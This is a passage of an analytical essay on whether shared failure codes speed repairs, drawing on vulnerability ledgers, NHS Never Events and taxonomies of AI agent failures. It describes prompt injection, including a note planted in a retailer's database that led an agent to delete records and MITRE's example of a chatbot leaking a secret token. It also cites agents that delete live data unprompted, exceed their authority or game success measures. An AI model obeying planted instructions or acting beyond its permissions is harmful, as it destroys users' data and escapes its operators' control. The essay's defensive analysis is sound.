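Existing studies of warnings suggest that a shared code might matter less than who receives the warning. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) scanned 129 organisations in March 2026 and sent 43 of them a report on their flaws. By November, 52% of the serious findings had disappeared at the organisations that received a report and 54% at those that did not. The comparison rests on only 79 findings, so it could have missed an improvement of up to 20 percentage points, but it would probably have shown a much larger one.

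*Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) had more success. Its researchers looked for servers that let strangers change the internet's address records, and notified computer security response teams instead of each server's owner. Their analysis suggests that the notices worked quickly and led to higher repair rates than among teams that received none. Following up on such problems is part of a response team's job, whereas the French reports were sent once, by email, with no authority behind them and no follow-up.

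### Anthropic's ledger

An even larger experiment in sending people reports has been running since April 2026. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI models to search widely used software for flaws, and the company keeps a public ledger of those found in open-source projects. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
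| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

VulnCheck's critical review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that another 4,866 findings were with maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, worked out that Anthropic's count of fixes is higher because it includes flaws that maintainers have patched but the ledger doesn't mark as fixed, while VulnCheck counted only the marked entries. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Maintainers had repaired about 4% of what they had received by VulnCheck's count, or about 12% by Anthropic's.

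Both shares are low partly because many of the reports are new. The ledger had gained more than 4,600 visible entries since September, and volunteers can't repair thousands of flaws in eight weeks. But Anthropic acknowledges that some serious flaws it reported more than 90 days ago are still undisclosed.

These repairs are delayed by a shortage of people who can check a report and then act on it, not by the lack of a code. Published findings have a number, such as ANT-2026-87DJGDRB, and a short label for the type of flaw. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked" on human validation. The maintainer of curl, a program for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Other maintainers have shipped a fix without publishing an advisory, so a flaw can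 be repaired without having a public code.

Matching is getting harder too. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in the ledger in September and more than 1,600 in November. Shared numbers don't prevent these duplicates because finders keep new flaws private until a patch is ready, so the second finder has no number to look up. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different people increasingly find the same flaw. For reports made from January 2027, the company will therefore publish serious flaws after 30 days and the rest after 45, instead of waiting 90. The shorter waits would make numbers public sooner, but they would also put pressure on maintainers. If repairs then sped up, it would again be hard to separate the effect of shared numbers from that of the deadline.

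### Types of flaw that refuse to disappear

Naming a type of mistake has not been enough to stop people making it. Cross-site scripting was the most common type in MITRE's 2006 count, and it still ranked first on MITRE's yearly list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses in 2025. Out-of-bounds writes, which include many of the old buffer overflows, were also on the 2025 list. They make up nearly half of the CVE records that Anthropic's ledger displays, although this partly reflects which software the models searched.

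People have long known how to prevent these mistakes. Goldstein and colleagues mention programming languages that manage memory safely, and ways of querying a database that keep a stranger's text separate from the command. The pattern behind these weaknesses is clear, but people are still unwilling to rewrite old code or change how programmers work.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a ranking always has a top 25, whether or not the mistakes have become rarer per million lines of code. The amount of software has grown enormously since 2006, and so has the effort to find its flaws. Without shared names, the mistakes might have been more common. But the list does rule out the most optimistic claim, that a shared name leads fairly quickly to a shared fix.

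### Reports and safer care

Medicine has collected incident reports for decades, which should be long enough to show whether they make patients safer. Gong concludes in *Challenges and Opportunities of Patient Safety Event Reporting*, a 2022 book chapter, that most reporting systems only store the reports and that there is "little or extremely limited evidence" that reporting improves safety.

The chapter's account of the systems suggests that the process stops once a report is filed. An earlier review of 48 systems, by Gong and others, found that 12 were simply electronic copies of paper forms. None gave useful feedback to the people who filed reports or had features to help staff learn from mistakes. Many people also chose "other" or "miscellaneous" instead of a category, so a computer could not group their reports. Gong thinks better categories would help, and has worked on systems that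 guide people through the form.

Evidence that shared codes help is limited, but it doesn't rule out a benefit. Safety is hard to measure from incident reports because a hospital whose staff report more will appear to have more accidents. Incident reports in England now reach the national database much sooner, but the published figures don't show whether any ward changed its practice sooner as a result.

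### Who can repair an agent

With an AI agent, it is often unclear whose job the repair is. At the furniture retailer, three organisations could each have prevented the deletion:

| Who | Possible repair | Who else benefits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Train the model to ignore instructions planted in data | Everyone who uses the new version of the model |
| The maker of the agent software | Mark the notes field as untrusted; ask a person before mass deletions | Customers who install the update |
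| The retailer | Give the agent an account that cannot delete live records | Nobody, unless other companies hear about it |

Shared codes would probably be most useful for the retailer's own repair. A developer can fix a hosted model once for all its customers, whether or not they know what went wrong, but a change to one retailer's account settings protects only that retailer, and the next company has to find out that it needs the same change. Existing identifiers fit this kind of repair worst, because a CVE number suits a flaw in a product, such as the agent software, rather than one company's insecure settings.

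Faults in the connections between agents and tools can involve still more companies. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on Anthropic's MCP standard. The software's makers had fixed the five flaws that the researchers publicized, but many of those reported privately were still unfixed. Researchers usually withhold details until a fix is ready, so the repairs may have led to the publicity. The difference therefore doesn't show that publicity, or the public record that comes with it, produced the repairs.

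In the best-documented agent incidents, the repair came before a shared code could have helped much. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak before the public learned of its CVE number, and Copilot is a hosted service, so customers had nothing to install. Replit acted after a well-known customer complained in public, and Hugging Face fixed its flaws before publishing anything.

No public account appears to describe an agent repair that began because someone looked up a shared code and found an earlier case. This is weak evidence against the codes, because most of them are less than two years old and companies seldom explain what prompted a repair, especially if it was a competitor's accident.

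Shared codes are most likely to speed up repairs in the ordinary software around the model. Flaws in OpenClaw, for example, can have CVE numbers and published fixes, but each owner has to install the update. A scanner can use those numbers to find outdated copies, just as it does for web servers. It could not detect that an agent has been given a password it should never have had.

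## Do shared codes fix categories too early?

Shared codes that speed up few repairs might still seem harmless. Some critics think they do damage, because they commit people to categories before anyone understands the failures. This objection has four premises:

1. Codes draw attention to some features of a failure and away from others.
2. People build tests, contracts and laws on the codes.
3. Changing a category then becomes slow and expensive.
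4. The first categories for AI agents are likely to be wrong.

The objection holds only if all four conditions are met. For example, categories do much lasting harm only if they are both wrong and hard to change.

Bowker and Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999) is the classic case for worrying about classifications. They studied how officials and professionals classify diseases, nursing work and, under apartheid, race. In their view, every category "valorizes some point of view and silences another", which is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They also list inertia among the normal properties of standards. For example, after the US government decided in 1997 to let people report more than one race on its forms, they expected the change to cost at least several million dollars.

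People can also keep using categories they don't believe in. Bowker and Star mention psychiatrists who use the terms of their profession's diagnostic manual with colleagues and accounting departments but often doubt the categories. A security team might keep filing agent failures under a poor label because its customers' contracts use that label.

None of this shows that the first categories for agents are wrong. Microsoft added seven categories to its list of agent failures after 14 months, so its first version was at least incomplete. But an incomplete list is easier to fix than a wrong one, because adding a category for something new leaves most old records unchanged, while moving the boundary between existing categories means reclassifying old records.

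### The fixes that "injection" suggests

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and is modelled on "SQL injection", the name of a much older attack. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text into a command, an attacker can type a command of his own and the database will carry it out. Programmers have a reliable remedy, the parameterised query, which keeps the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database treats the text as data, whatever it contains.

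In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it encourages people to expect a remedy as reliable as the one for SQL injection. A language model receives its instructions and any outside text as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts which token is likely to come next. It has no separate channel for data, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Developers can mark outside text as data or train the model to give it less weight, but these measures only make an attack less likely to work.

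David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its special rights on the attacker's behalf. This description directs attention to what the deputy is allowed to do. David C likes the rule that when a model processes text from somebody, its rights should drop to that person's. Under that rule, the furniture retailer's agent would have had only the angry customer's rights while reading their notes, and could not have deleted anyone else's record.

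CWE has an entry for this weakness, CWE-1427, which dates from November 2024. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* places it under command injection, and the word "neutralization" in the title implies that software can make hostile text harmless. The description is closer to David C's view, since it explains that a model often has no way to tell which instructions are malicious. But the defences that MITRE recommended in the version of January 2026 fit the SQL analogy better:

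| Defence | MITRE's entry | David C |
|---|---|---|
| Remove misleading or dangerous input | Effectiveness "High" | Be wary of blocking known bad phrases, because attackers can always rephrase |
| Separate outside text from the developer's instructions | Effectiveness "Moderate" | Makes attacks harder but cannot stop them |
| Limit what the system can do | Not among the listed defences | The main focus of a secure design |

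In one of MITRE's worked examples, a program asks for two CWE numbers and has a chatbot explain the difference. An attacker adds a request for a poem about parrots in the style of a pirate. MITRE's fix is to reject anything that isn't a CWE number, which works because valid input has a rigid form. But a customer may legitimately write almost anything in the retailer's notes field, including "please delete my account".

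In another example, an agent that tells jokes reveals a secret token from its instructions. MITRE first adds an instruction to refuse requests for secrets, and describes the risk as "significantly mitigated". It suggests keeping secrets out of the instructions only afterwards, though by David C's reasoning that step would come first.

The entry fits the claim that a name can steer people towards the wrong fix, but MITRE may have left out excessive privileges because CWE covers them in separate entries. David C's evidence about developers is also informal, based on the observation that many security professionals with experience of web applications seemed to assume the two attacks were alike. Nobody appears to have tested whether developers who hear "confusable deputy" build safer systems.

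There is a good case for keeping the name "prompt injection". It describes the attacker's action fairly well, and years of reports and warnings already use it. A new name would add another synonym for people to search for. The history of "confused deputy" is misleading too, because developers can fix ordinary confused deputy vulnerabilities, so David C has to add "inherently".

Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection can also be a useful warning. According to the NCSC's David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had put databases behind many websites without protecting them, and AI could follow the same course. ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC* also used the comparison as a warning when it reported an earlier statement from the agency.

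MITRE has already separated the name from the weakness to some extent. Its entry for CWE-1427 lists "prompt injection" only as an alternate term, for an attack that may exploit this weakness or others. MITRE could rewrite the entry's list of defences, or even its title, without changing the number. GCVE's page for CWE-1427 showed 19 vulnerabilities in August 2026, and all of them could keep their code. Correcting the advice would be much easier than persuading everyone to adopt a new name.

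### Tests in which somebody always attacks

Codes written mainly for attacks might also influence which failures people test for. InjecAgent, a test suite from 2024, measures whether an agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in its tools' results. Kumar and colleagues compared it with their Agent Incident Registry. InjecAgent combines 17 ordinary tools with 62 attacks, so all 1,054 of its cases involve an attacker. The registry contains 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which involved actual harm.

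An agent could therefore pass all 1,054 tests and still delete a database without anyone prompting it to. To test for that, researchers would have to vary the agent's workload, the state of its environment, its permissions and its means of recovery, without adding any hostile text.

However, the figure of 92 exaggerates the gap. Only 38 of those failures involve a generative AI system that itself took the action, and 34 of the 38 caused actual harm. Most of the others involve physical machines that don't use generative AI, which are outside InjecAgent's scope.

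The comparison shows that a good score on InjecAgent is no evidence that an agent avoids accidents, but it doesn't show that shared codes caused InjecAgent to leave accidents out. InjecAgent was designed to study indirect prompt injection, so leaving them out was a choice of subject. It also predates OWASP's agentic list and Microsoft's taxonomy. The name "prompt injection" may have influenced the choice, but so may convenience. Researchers can generate hundreds of attacks and check whether the agent obeyed, while testing for accidents requires a realistic workplace in which something can go wrong without an attack.

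Other researchers have tested for accidents. *Agent Meltdowns*, for example, exposed agents to ordinary errors. There is better evidence that a list can influence what people buy, since some customers chose security products by how much of ATT&CK each product covered.

### England's Never Events

English hospitals provide the clearest example of a category that became hard to change. In 2009 the National Health Service (NHS) adopted a list of eight "Never Events", an idea from the United States. The list now has 15 types, including surgery on the wrong part of the body and objects left inside a patient.

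Never events were first defined as "largely preventable". In 2015 the NHS changed "largely" to "wholly", according to *Never events*, a 2021 report by the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch. An event now qualifies only if a strong national safeguard exists, such as a syringe connector that won't fit the wrong tube.

HSIB analysed ten of its investigations, covering seven types of Never Event that made up more than 96% of those recorded in 2018/19. It found that the safeguards were neither strong nor systemic, so the events did not meet the definition of a Never Event.

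NHS England (2024) then assessed the whole list of Never Events and found that for 11 of 18 types and subtypes, the main safeguard removed the hazard or made it physically harder for staff to cause harm. The other seven depended mainly on staff following procedures, such as checklists, so the NHS had no strong means of preventing them. These seven include wrong-site surgery, wrong implants and retained objects, which accounted for 77 of the 93 Never Events that NHS England (2026) provisionally counted for April to June 2026.

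In 2010 the government promised contractual penalties for incidents labelled Never Events. The NHS later dropped the penalties because they reinforced the perception of a blame culture, but hospitals still had to investigate every Never Event, about 400 a year out of roughly 2.4 million reported incidents. In NHS England's *Detailed findings from the 2024 consultation on the Never Events framework*, some respondents objected that these investigations took time from more useful work. Many associated the term with blame, although some Never Events happen when staff have done everything the rules require.

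Revision was slow:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2018 | The Care Quality Commission, the regulator, recommends a review |
| January 2021 | HSIB recommends removing events without strong safeguards |
| April 2021 | The NHS agrees that some safeguards are weaker than it had thought |
| February to May 2024 | NHS England consults the public |
| September 2025 | NHS England publishes the outcome and announces work on alternatives |
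| July 2026 | NHS England is still counting events under the 2018 list |

Of the 864 responses to the consultation, 48% favoured a new system that would not require every event to be wholly preventable. Another 26% wanted the list to keep only events with strong safeguards, 18% wanted to abolish the list, and 8% wanted no change. NHS England's *Never Events framework* chooses the most popular option, but keeps the existing rules in force while staff and patients help to develop a replacement.

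People had also become attached to particular entries. Of the 109 who commented in favour of a shorter list, ten would support it only if their own speciality's event stayed on. *Towards a safer NHS*, an article in the British Journal of Nursing, raised a more principled objection, questioning whether removing events was in the spirit of improving safety. Hospitals use the list to argue for money for equipment, so removing an event may also weaken the case for that funding.

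This is good evidence that revision can be slow, but it does little to show that the NHS fixed its categories too early. The original wording, "largely preventable", was closer to the truth, and the mistake came in a revision six years later. Most of the event types were also clear enough. Surgeons know what an operation on the wrong knee is, for example. The problem was the revised definition, which made the same claim about preventability for every event on the list.

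The "Rogue Agents" category in OWASP's agentic list carries a similar risk because it suggests something about the agent's character. "Deleted live data" would be a safer label because it would still be accurate if investigators changed their minds about the cause.

The NHS did make smaller changes. According to NHS England's *Never Events policy and framework*, it excluded dental anaesthetic injections in 2019 and removal of the wrong tooth from April 2021, because the safeguards were too weak. Even these changes made the figures harder to compare. HSIB's table adds up to 496 Never Events in 2018/19, and Hunt, who chairs Patient Safety Watch, gives 403 for the year to March 2026. Part of that fall may come from excluding these dental incidents.

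Part of the decline is probably real. Cases of staff connecting patients to air instead of oxygen fell from 50 in 2018/19 to eight in 2022/23, after a national alert told hospitals to remove nearly all the devices that made the mistake possible. NHS England thinks the alert, rather than the event's place on the list, was the likely cause.

### Revising a list in nine months

Some publishers of AI failure codes have moved much faster than the NHS. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* describes how the company revised its taxonomy after nine months. The first version had separate categories for prompt injection and for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Cisco found that researchers would probably disagree about the hardest cases, and that software trained to detect the two became less reliable. Cisco therefore merged the two categories and kept the finer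 distinctions at a lower level of the taxonomy.

Cisco also added a category for agents that go wrong without an outside instruction. It covers agents that exceed their authority, drift from their goal or game the measure of success. The Replit deletion is now an example of an agent exceeding its authority. If the objection were right, we wouldn't expect a company that sells security products to notice that its list covered too little about accidents and change it. But the list was only nine months old, so few contracts or laws depended on it, and Cisco doesn't report how much the change burdened its customers.

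The revision also introduced a problem by reusing a code. OB-002 meant jailbreaks in the first version and means "Agentic Autonomy Failures" in the second. Someone who searches records from both versions for OB-002 will find both kinds of failure and won't be able to tell them apart by the code alone.

Permanent identifiers avoid this problem. They also make it easier to correct early names, which Mann and Christey expected people would have to do. The Replit deletion can keep the identifier AIR-2025-0061 whatever analysts decide about its cause.

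### What goes unseen without categories

Waiting for better categories also has drawbacks. Bowker and Star describe how hospital records once left out much of what nurses did. One nurse complained that "we were just thrown in with the cost of the room". Researchers in Iowa then defined 336 nursing tasks, from giving pain relief through the spine to helping a patient cough. Hospitals could use the list to compare nurses' work and budget for it.

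The same list could also help managers monitor nurses more closely or give some of their tasks to less skilled staff. The researchers knew this and still added more than 50 tasks after 1992, evidently because they thought being invisible was worse.

ATLAS had no code for the Replit deletion, which involved no attacker, and would have had none for the PocketOS deletion nine months later, so each could easily have looked like a one-off. A rough category such as "agent deleted live data without an attacker" would have grouped the two, even if somebody had to split it later.

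### Safeguards for early categories

People who publish codes can do several things to make their mistakes easier to correct. The evidence for most of them is thin:

| Safeguard | How it helps | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent numbers that nobody reuses | Records survive a change of category | CVE has long kept a trace of withdrawn numbers; Cisco's OB-002 shows the confusion that reuse can cause |
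| Several codes per case | Nobody has to choose one explanation early | Most of the registry's coded records have more than one; this helps searches but complicates counts |
| An "other" category that somebody reviews | Shows what the list is missing | 113 of the registry's 487 records have "other" as the route to failure; a second person checked every record's labels, but Kumar and colleagues don't report searching this group for new categories |
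| Dated versions | Readers can tell which definition applied | CWE dates its changes; nobody seems to have measured the benefit |
| Written rules for hard cases | Different people choose the same code | Trained ATT&CK coders with guidelines agreed fairly well, but the study did not isolate the effect of the rules |

An "other" category needs a sensible place in the hierarchy as well as a reviewer. The International Classification of Diseases has many "not elsewhere classified" categories, but none at the top level, so an unusual heart disease stays near other heart diseases. An archive of agent failures could put "other data loss" under "data loss", so that a search for deletions would still find an odd one.

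Nearly a quarter of the registry's records have "other" as the route to failure, and these could easily include a recurring type that nobody has named. Kumar and colleagues made such a type easier to find by keeping the original, more detailed description of each route alongside the broad category. Anyone who later comes up with better categories can sort the records again without going back to every source.

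MITRE warns that CWE-1427 may be the wrong code when a program builds its prompt from an outside source it shouldn't have trusted, as may happen in indirect prompt injection. By that rule, EchoLeak and the note in the retailer's database might both need a different code. MITRE's warning doesn't include a replacement, so two careful analysts could still choose different ones.

Detailed rules can also become too long for anyone to follow. Bowker and Star cite a 1927 manual on deaths with more than one cause. Its 8,300 terms allowed 34 million combinations. Full instructions for the task, which most doctors found boring, would have filled 61 volumes of 1,000 pages each.

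Cisco's answer is to have an AI model apply the full written rules to each case. Under one rule, if someone completely undoes the damage an agent caused, the case may lose its label for a harmful outcome but keeps the record that the agent exceeded its authority. A model could apply thousands of such rules where a person might get bored, but it could also apply a bad rule with perfect consistency. Cisco's post gives no figures on how often the model's labels match experts' labels.

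Legal definitions are harder to correct than any of these lists. New York had already adopted some of California's key definitions when the Hugging Face breach turned out to fall outside one of them. Within about three months, three US agencies published a definition that covers such a breach, but they could act quickly because their guidance is voluntary. California may also have wanted its definition to be narrow.
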